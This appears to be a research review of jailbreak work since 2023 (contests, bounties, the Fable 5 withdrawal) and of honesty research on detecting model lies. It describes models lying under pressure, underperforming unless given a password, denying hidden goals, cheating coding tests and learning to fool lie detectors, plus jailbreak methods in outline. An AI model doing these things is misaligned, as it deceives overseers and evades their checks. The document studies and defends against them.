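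ChatGPT is the most likely cause of that early turn towards security. It gave researchers a famous system that refused requests, and its users were already sharing ways around the refusals. But researchers could not have developed GCG with ChatGPT alone, because GCG needs access to a model's internals. Open-weight chatbots such as Vicuna, released in March 2023, and Llama 2, released in July, provided that access. Researchers have relied on open-weight models ever since. These models made up 24 of the 33 in HarmBench and all eight in the MLCommons benchmark.

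ChatGPT, the open-weight chatbots and GCG all appeared within eight months, and each made the next more useful to researchers, so paper counts can't show how much each contributed to the growth. The later benchmarks probably helped sustain it by giving newcomers ready-made requests, code and a judge. Chao and colleagues named ten papers that had used parts of JailbreakBench within two months of its release. Most of those projects had probably begun before the benchmark came out, so it did more to make existing work easier than to draw new people in.

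## What have companies, contests and governments put into finding jailbreaks?

Since 2023, companies and governments have paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks through contests and bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reports of a particular kind of flaw. The sums are modest. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a single jailbreak, and Gray Swan's largest contest yet, which opened in October 2026, offered $300,000 in all. A jailbreak can cost the model's developer far more. In June 2026, the US government's response to an alleged jailbreak kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

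### Contests open to the public

| Date | Contest | Prizes | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | HackAPrompt | over $35,000 | about 2,800 | over 600,000 prompts |
| August 2023 | DEF CON exercise | graphics cards | 2,244 | over 17,000 conversations with eight models |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's test of its classifiers | $55,000 paid | 339 | four people passed all eight questions |
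| March–April 2025 | Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute | $171,800 | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, over 60,000 of them successful |

These contests rewarded different things. In HackAPrompt, an online competition, people tried to make a model ignore its instructions and print a set phrase, which a program could check exactly. Because the phrase was harmless, the contest was closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking. The exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, had White House support and 21 challenges, some of which had nothing to do with refusal. One student got a chatbot to say that 9 + 10 = 21, which is a failure of truthfulness.

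Anthropic paid for jailbreaks in the narrow sense. In August 2024 it offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An early version of its Constitutional Classifiers withstood 183 testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try a version that refused fewer harmless requests. Four people got past the safeguards on every question, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In May 2025 the company raised its top reward to $25,000.

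The contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute in 2025 shifted from attacking chatbots to attacking agents. Prompt injections worked about 27% of the time, compared with about 6% for direct requests to break the rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* used a similar contest as an experiment, with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 participants together broke every defence tested.

When Gray Swan relaunched its red teaming contest in October 2026, it paid only for prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports how much the work has changed since the company's first contest in September 2024, when contestants broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models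 from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to build a web page or plant a forum post. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan didn't work hard to keep people interested. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best contestants to work on tests for clients.

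### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI keeps its search for the most dangerous jailbreaks private. It has run a biology bounty since July 2025, when it announced a ten-question challenge in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Applicants needed experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten questions answered with a single jailbreak prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

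In April 2026, OpenAI cut the challenge to five questions for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the $25,000 would go only to the first prompt that got all five answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI no longer listed a fixed reward for using several prompts, though it could make smaller awards for partial success.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants can now join at any time, and the programme moves on to each new frontier model. OpenAI still vets applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round that agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI did not say in July whether anyone had won the earlier rewards.

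OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. According to OpenAI (2026), it pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, agents that take harmful actions, and leaks of the company's own information, among other things. It does not pay for getting a chatbot to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find.

The split makes sense because a tester can demonstrate a prompt injection on a harmless target, while a public prize for biology jailbreaks would invite anyone to try to extract weapons instructions. Minor jailbreaks are also so easy to find that a public bounty would probably bring in more reports than the company could handle.

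### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found the bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

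Reports differ on how that came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Jassy mentioned the bypass during a call with the White House about something else, and that officials suggested taking it to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials specifically to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

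A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using the models without government permission. It also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m., three days after launch, it had switched off both models for everyone.

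Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were already known and that other public models could find them too. Testers, including the US government and the UK institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall.

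David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different account. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner found a jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

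The published evidence favours Anthropic on whether the bypass was dangerous. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tried, including a small one of its own, could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. Neither piece of evidence is independent, because Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and ran the model tests itself, but the government's letter contained no details to counter this evidence. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it with the company.

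The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the same report, officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

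Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic's new classifier was blocking Amazon's technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had also agreed to work on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

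The order also affected OpenAI. At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

The timing was bad for Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion and which had announced on 1 June that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out how hard it is to do that with a key product off the market. Anthropic's prospectus listed the June order among the risks to its business and warned that similar orders could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A company in that position has a strong financial reason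 to work on refusals. It also has a reason to work on the jailbreaks that officials are likely to notice, which may not be the most harmful ones.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the dispute was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale adds up scores for four things:

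- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it is rated level 0, whatever its other scores.

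The same output can therefore rate highly one year and 0 later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have rated highly, but one that does so today would rate 0, because every scanner detects it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also rate 0. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that result, though it is sensible to measure harm against what attackers can already do. Anthropic now takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws.

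### What the prize money measures

Prize money is a poor measure of the effort people put into finding jailbreaks. Anthropic estimated that people spent 3,700 hours on its public test in February 2025. The $55,000 it paid came to about $15 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Of the 339 participants, 335 got nothing. In the 2025 agent contest, the prizes came to less than ten cents per attack. Most people must have taken part for interest, reputation or the chance of a job.

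Companies spend far more on their own staff than on rewards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Leading AI companies commonly advertise research salaries of $300,000 a year or more, so OpenAI's $50,000 reward is at most two months' pay for one researcher. Government spending on jailbreaks is harder to isolate. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but that budget covered AI risks of every kind.

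OpenAI may have doubled its reward because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, but it could equally be more worried about biology, or have to pay more to attract a shrinking pool of skilled testers. Rewards for ordinary security flaws have risen faster. OpenAI's first bug bounty paid at most $20,000 in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023). By November 2026 an exceptional finding could earn $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times the top reward for a biology jailbreak.

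Non-disclosure agreements also hide much of what the money buys. There is a good reason for them, because a working method for extracting weapons instructions is dangerous to publish. But other researchers can't check an unpublished finding or build a defence against it, and a count of papers will miss the work. Companies release some of it in summary. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, reports how many serious vulnerabilities Anthropic's paid attackers found. The public contests have been much more open, and HackAPrompt, DEF CON and the 2025 agent contest all led to published reports or data.

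### Prizes for honesty

Two fairly large contests come closest to an honesty equivalent of the jailbreak prizes. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI to report what it knows. The contest's central example was an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while a person watching the screen does not. Training the AI to report the theft is difficult because the person can reward it only for answers that look right on the screen.

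The center paid for written proposals, not for experiments or for catching a model in a lie. A proposal could win if it dealt with the counterexamples the center already knew of, even if the judges thought of a new one. The center received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 prizes of $1,000. The total of $274,000 was more than the prize fund of the 2025 agent contest.

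In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that anyone can download. It suggested looking for deception, hidden motives and deliberately poor performance on tests, alongside problems such as the misuse of tools. OpenAI paid for documented flaws that others could reproduce, so this contest was closer to a bounty. It also promised to publish a set of tests based on the results. Because the contest covered more than honesty, the total prize fund does not show how much went to findings about honesty.

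So the size of the prizes doesn't show that funders have neglected honesty. The larger difference is that both contests were single events, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak can now submit it to a permanent programme. A bounty needs a result that a judge can check quickly. A judge can do that with answers to five biology questions, but to confirm that a model lied, the judge would have to establish what it believed. OpenAI's public safety bounty may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. Few lies would qualify, because they usually have no such fix.

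Governments have also put less pressure on companies over honesty. The nearest equivalent to the Fable 5 order is Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in spring 2023. The Italian data-protection regulator was mainly concerned with privacy and children's access, but it also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. That was a complaint about truthfulness, and the regulator did not have to show that the model had the correct information.

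## Who writes the papers, and why did academics choose this problem?

University researchers probably write most of the published papers on jailbreaks, though nobody seems to have counted how many come from universities, companies and nonprofits. Their reasons for choosing the subject are harder to establish. Studying jailbreaks takes few resources, the results are easy to score, and the work fits an existing academic field. But ChatGPT's refusals were also failing in public, which was a good reason to study the problem.

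### Universities, companies and countries

The best figures on who writes the papers cover all of AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts English-language articles on AI safety by the countries where their authors work. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Share of world total |
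|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |

These shares imply a world total of about 56,000 articles, roughly 25 times as many as Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences over nearly the same years. ETO must therefore use a much broader definition of safety, as well as search more widely. American output in its data grew by two thirds in five years, while safety papers at the ten conferences increased seventeenfold between 2020 and 2024. The table therefore shows which countries had many potential jailbreak researchers and where their numbers were growing fastest, but it doesn't show who wrote the jailbreak papers.

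Eight of the ten organizations with the most articles are universities or public research bodies. Carnegie Mellon University, where Zou and colleagues developed GCG, leads with 646, and Tsinghua University in Beijing follows with 588. Among the top ten companies, the engineering firm Bosch has 93 articles and the tenth company has 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list. Both do a lot of safety research, but a company can use a finding without publishing it.

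The NDSS Symposium, a security conference, accepted 265 papers for 2026 and lists where each author works. At least five of the papers have "jailbreak" or "jailbreaking" in the title, and the first author of each works at a Chinese university or research institute. Three have co-authors from companies, including Alibaba and Ant Group, but none of the five has an author from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Five papers are far too few to describe the whole field, and searching titles misses some relevant work, such as a German-led paper on attacking individual neurons in models trained to be safe.

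Roytburg and Miller found that 78% of the 20,690 people who published safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 had only one paper in the collection. Some were probably students who had not yet had time to publish a second. Still, the figure suggests that much of the work comes from people who stay in the field only briefly, and they would have good reason to prefer a problem they can start on quickly.

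### Where the papers appear

Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, 97.1% appeared at general conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. This mostly reflects which conferences they chose, since the general conferences also published 97.5% of all the papers in the collection. The other 63 safety papers appeared at three small ethics conferences, slightly more than expected from those conferences' share of the collection.

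Security conferences, which their count leaves out, also publish jailbreak research. Shen and colleagues presented their study at one of the largest, ACM CCS. For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues collected all 72 papers that depended on language models from four security conferences (USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS) and four software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. In about half of these, the researchers used models as tools, for example to find bugs in software. Another 38 were about the security or safety of the models themselves, and only some of those dealt with jailbreaks. Over the same two years, the ten AI conferences accepted 740 safety papers.

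The AI conferences published more mainly because they are much bigger. NDSS's five papers were about 2% of the 265 in its programme. If red-teaming made up its usual share of safety research in 2025, it accounted for a little over 1% of papers at the ten AI conferences that year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on titles and the other on classifying abstracts, but they don't suggest that AI conferences devote an unusually large share of their papers to the subject.

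Conference figures also miss work that is never peer reviewed, so they probably understate companies' part in the field. *LLM in the Middle* notes that much research on language-model security appears only on arXiv or in companies' technical reports and blog posts.

### Easy to start and easy to score

Most jailbreak attacks require only the ability to send a model messages and read its replies. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* compares 34 well-known attacks, of which 25 need only this access, three also need a second model to practise on, and six need the target's internals. Seven of the nine attacks from 2023 needed only this access, so academics could take part from the beginning without a company's help. GCG is one of the six that need the target's internals, but researchers can run it on open-weight models.

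But ordinary access is also enough to test chatbots for many other problems, so it can't explain why academics chose jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested models for lying by asking questions under different conditions and comparing the answers.

Many attacks also need little computing. The same review found that attacks which rewrite a whole prompt generally need less computation than those which search for individual words or characters, although the more elaborate attacks can need a lot. One person wrote *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) at a hackathon run by the nonprofit Apart Research, with no outside funding and with computing from the organizers. Other academic projects have had public money. The US National Science Foundation lists three of its grants under *Don't listen to me*, a study of jailbreak prompts presented at USENIX Security.

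Newcomers can often build on existing code, since the developers of 28 of the 34 attacks have published theirs. That share is probably higher than usual, because well-known attacks are more likely to have public code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found code for 44% of a wider sample of papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (models stating invented things as fact). Of the 31 benchmarks they studied on these subjects, only 39% came with code that ran without changes, but getting code to work and running it took about two hours on average.

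Benchmarks with working code received more citations per day than those with no available code, which suggests that researchers favour what they can use immediately. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between citations and having an author from a company, though with 31 benchmarks they could easily have missed a small effect. They found a much stronger link between citations and the prominence of a benchmark's most-cited author. These are all correlations, and prominent researchers may make better benchmarks.

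There is good evidence that jailbreaks are cheap to study, but the idea that this drew people to them is conjecture. Nobody seems to have compared the cost of a typical jailbreak paper with that of a typical paper on another safety problem.

Researchers can also sum up a jailbreak paper's result in one number, the attack success rate. Silva and Oduro's figures show how common automated scoring is in safety research. A paper can count in more than one row of this table.

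| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Designing attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

These figures set safety apart from ethics, but they can't explain why safety researchers would pick jailbreaks, though they are often taken as a sign that researchers choose problems they can score by machine. Even if all 422 red-teaming papers used automated metrics, at least 92% of the other safety papers must have used them too for the overall figure to reach 93.8%. Interpretability researchers also score their work by machine.

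Jailbreak research may still have an advantage because its papers use the same measure, so a newcomer knows what result to beat. But *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* points out that the results are hard to compare because papers define attackers and success so differently. This could even make publishing easier, since a team that chooses its own test conditions is more likely to report an improvement. No study has tested whether the shared measure attracts researchers.

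### An old field with a familiar format

Some leading jailbreak researchers had previously studied how to fool image-recognition systems. Zico Kolter, one of GCG's inventors, had developed a way to train image classifiers to provably resist small changes in a picture. Nicholas Carlini, who helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, was already known in 2017 for breaking defences of image classifiers. These researchers knew how to search for an input that makes a model fail and how to test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

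It is less clear how many others made the same move, and only a study that followed individual careers could settle it. Roytburg and Miller counted most robustness research, including work on images, as safety research, so people who had published on image attacks since 2020 at the conferences they covered should appear in the collection more than once. But more than three quarters of the authors appear only once. Experienced researchers may have led many of the projects, but they were probably a minority of the people doing the work.

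Reviewers at security conferences also know how to judge an attack paper. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, listed jailbreaks and prompt injection among the attacks it would consider for its 2026 meeting. Every submission on machine learning security had to describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack was. USENIX rejected papers without review if they had no relevance to the security of computer systems, and it ruled out robustness papers that were mainly about accidental errors, such as noise in the data.

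A jailbreak paper easily meets security conferences' requirement for an attacker, because someone is always trying to get past the refusals. A paper on whether a chatbot lies to an ordinary user has no attacker in the usual sense, so it would be harder to submit to those conferences. This difference separates the two subjects more clearly than any other proposed reason for academics to prefer jailbreaks. It matters less at AI conferences, which publish most of the work and don't require an attacker.

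The USENIX rules date from 2025, when the boom was well under way, so they show what reviewers accept now but not what drew researchers in 2023. Comparing acceptance rates for jailbreak papers and other safety papers would give better evidence. Without that comparison, the idea that academics chose jailbreaks because reviewers understood them remains a conjecture.

### A failure in public

The simplest explanation is that academics saw a real product failing and studied the failure. The timing supports this. Researchers had been attacking image classifiers for years before ChatGPT, with automated scores and reviewers who understood the work, yet they published only a few papers on getting past a chatbot's refusals. Because those advantages already existed, they can't explain by themselves why the subject took off in 2023. The new factor was the release of ChatGPT. Researchers also followed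 later products, turning to agents as companies released them.

But researchers who mainly wanted to understand a failure in real products would presumably study how people use them, yet only 0.8% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined, or about 17, used evidence from deployed systems. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined real conversations and described how jailbreaks arise and develop in practice as largely unexplored. Many researchers also kept testing old models, as Fang and colleagues' collection of attacks shows.

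The 0.8% probably understates the interest in real products. Silva and Oduro worked from titles and abstracts, and a researcher who sends test questions to GPT-4 is testing a commercial product even if the paper is counted only as using automated metrics. In their data, 22% of red-teaming papers mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 11% of all safety papers and 2% of those on interpretability. General references to "harmful content" did not count. Abstracts are weak evidence of researchers' motives.

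Jailbreak research probably grew rapidly when it did because of the public failures, and many people could join in because the work was inexpensive and used familiar methods. This also helps explain the papers on old models, which are cheap to test and easy to break.

Chatbots also made false statements in public from the start, so visible failure can't fully explain why academics preferred jailbreaks to other problems. Chu and colleagues' sample, which runs from ChatGPT's release to November 2024, contains 258 papers on jailbreaks and 116 on hallucination. That difference may be due more to how they found the papers than to what academics preferred to study. Most of the papers came from four hand-picked online lists of safety research. A broader search for hallucination returned about 37,100 results, though most only mentioned it as background.

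## How much research has gone into honesty over the same years?

In the narrowest count of honesty papers, Silva and Oduro found 14 mainly about scheming and deception at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, compared with 422 on red-teaming. Staffing estimates show a much smaller gap, and the gap in papers disappears if all research on the inner workings of models counts as honesty research. Honesty research has moved from testing whether models repeat popular myths to testing whether their lies can be detected.

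### From popular myths to hidden knowledge

In a 2021 call for proposals that offered funding, Evans distinguished several ways a model can produce a falsehood. It can invent something, repeat a misconception learned from people, or write something false because a user asked for it. Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a test for misconceptions, the same year. The larger models of the time did worse on it because they had learned the misconceptions better. As Ren and colleagues point out, even larger models later reversed that trend, so a higher score may only mean that a model knows more.

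Keeping a model honest about things people can't check is a harder problem. Evans described an experiment proposed by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Researchers would train a model to translate German, Spanish and French, reward it for honest answers to questions about the German and Spanish, and see whether it was also honest about the French. In December 2021 the center published a report on the general problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge. It later held its prize contest on the same problem.

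A year later Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to read the answer from a model's activations. They turned each question into two statements, one for "yes" and one for "no", and trained a probe to give each a probability of being true. The probe had no labelled answers. It learned by minimizing

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. But a probe that tracked what a typical person would answer, rather than what is true, could satisfy the formula equally well. In 2023 other teams trained probes on statements labelled true or false. They also found that adding the right pattern to a model's activations could make its answers more truthful.

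### Separating lies from mistakes

Ren and colleagues built MASK, the test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie, from 1,500 examples. Each centres on a question, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. A second language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the model answers 5% under pressure but 11% when asked neutrally, it lied. A model that answers 15% every time is honest but wrong, because the true figure was 11.4%. The automated verdicts on lying matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

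*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the test. Some prompts push the model to lie about well-known facts or information in its instructions. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. The disinformation prompts overlap with jailbreak research, which also tests whether models will write fake news. A model that refuses has not lied, so refusal training can improve an honesty score.

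Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, all from early 2025 or before. The rates range from 27% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None of the leading models openly told the truth in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or had no consistent belief about it in at least another 27%.

Honesty scores fell as training compute rose, but this correlation doesn't show that larger models are more willing to lie. The score in this comparison is the share of examples without a lie, and by this definition a model with no consistent belief cannot lie. Smaller models know less, so they probably avoid lying this way more often, which could explain some of the fall. Ren and colleagues think the differences in honesty probably come from how developers design and fine-tune their models, not just from capability.

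MASK also leaves out deception by omission, and it puts models in roles where lying is part of the job. *Lie and deception detectors*, in Shallow Review's online catalogue of safety research, lists the objection that a model playing a liar may not intend to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding obvious fiction and using situations where a false answer could mislead real people.

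### Testing the lie detectors

MASK measures how often models lie, while Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, measures how well detectors distinguish models' lies from their honest statements. The lies may be about a public fact, something in the model's instructions, or the model itself. The model may lie because the situation encourages it, because someone trained it to, or because of its own motives. Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could recognize from the conversation alone.

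Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used a similar mix of lies to compare methods on Anthropic's Claude models. They had five settings:

| Setting | How the model lies | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | plays a role that calls for a false statement | answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harm pressure | picks a wrong answer when the user hints at a harmful purpose | answers correctly when the question is neutral |
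| Password lock | gets maths problems wrong, as trained, unless the prompt contains a password | solves them with the password |
| Secret instruction | denies knowing about an instruction written in code | obeys the instruction |
| Hidden goal | denies a goal that training gave it | sometimes reveals the goal under other prompts |

Wang and colleagues allowed the methods to train only on unrelated material, not on labelled examples from these settings, because a developer who already knew which statements were lies would not need a detector.

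They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Showing the model its own statements and asking whether they were false scored 0.82 on average. The best technique, which gave the model general honesty training before asking the same question, scored 0.88. It would rank about 12 out of 100 such pairs incorrectly, instead of 18. Probes for truth did worse than these simple methods.

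The share of lies a detector catches depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept, so an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that it catches 88% of them. False alarms matter most when the target is rare, whether a detector is screening for lies or a filter is screening for weapons requests.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models lie less. They trained them on examples in which a system prompt instructed the model to deceive people, for instance by playing down dangerous faults in cars, and the model admitted this when asked. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%, though honesty was hardest to improve in the case of the hidden goal.

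The 27% does not estimate how often Claude tells the truth. Three of the five settings used models that researchers had trained to lie or underperform. In the harm-pressure setting, the team kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly when the user hinted at harm, so its honesty there started at 0%. Claude normally refused such questions, so the team had to write the start of its reply to get an answer. Wang and colleagues took no position on whether a model that cannot refuse should lie to a dangerous user, but they wanted developers to be able to detect such lies.

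They were also unsure whether every wrong answer was a lie. In follow-up conversations, the password-locked model admitted mistakes in 77% of its wrong solutions, but also "admitted" mistakes in 40% of its correct ones. Training had taught three of the models to lie or underperform, but not to defend their lies when asked to judge them. Simply asking could be much less effective with a model that had learned to defend its lies.

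### Censored models as a natural test

Shallow Review's *AI deception evals* records the common criticism that deception research uses contrived scenarios. Research on models trained to lie has a similar weakness, because the trained behaviour may be easier to detect than lies that arise in ordinary products.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Chinese models that developers had already trained to censor political topics, so it required no special training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. But they sometimes answer correctly, so the information must be in the models.

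The team had a language model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that one Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them. To check the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and had another model verify those facts.

The censored model also did well when asked to judge its own answers, nearly matching an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute. The most reliable ways to get truthful answers were dropping the usual chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and general honesty training. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

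This test is more realistic than one that uses models trained to lie, but it covers only one kind of dishonesty. Occasional correct answers also don't establish what the model believes, because it may have learned both the official version and the accurate one without treating either as its own view.

Several of the methods came from jailbreak research, including starting the model's answer for it and removing the pattern in its activations that leads to refusal. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the refusal pattern would have worked best if they had chosen questions the model always refused, but they favoured questions that produced a mixture of lies and truthful answers. A literature survey could reasonably classify a paper like this under either jailbreaks or honesty.

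### Training against a detector

A developer could use a lie detector during training by penalizing a model whenever the detector flags its answer, but the model might learn to fool the detector instead of being honest. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) studied this using 65,000 synthetic conversations at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that also tested attacks on leading models. Accurate detectors produced mostly honest models, but with poor detectors, more than 80% of responses became deceptive.

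FAR.AI's newsletter *The Deception Problem* describes a later experiment in which coding models could cheat by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passed its tests. As the models learned to cheat, they also came to treat cheating as honest, which undermines a detector that looks for statements the model believes are false. When the researchers penalized models for setting off the detector, some learned to write convincing justifications for cheating. The models stayed honest when the penalty was high and the training kept them close to the original, honest model.

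In February 2026, FAR.AI gathered about 25 researchers to discuss how to evaluate work on deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports near-unanimous support for requiring researchers to explain in their papers how they know a model is lying. The participants' favourite idea for a test was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another tries to catch it. They thought simple tests in which a model is told to lie were too easy to be informative.

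But most participants did not want to require papers on lie detectors to test what happens when a model trains against the detector. Two voted to make this test essential, five called it desirable, and nine wanted to drop it from the list. They thought the question was important but too large for every paper to answer. Jailbreak researchers have gone further in asking for tests against attackers who adapt to a defence, though many of their papers still leave these tests out.

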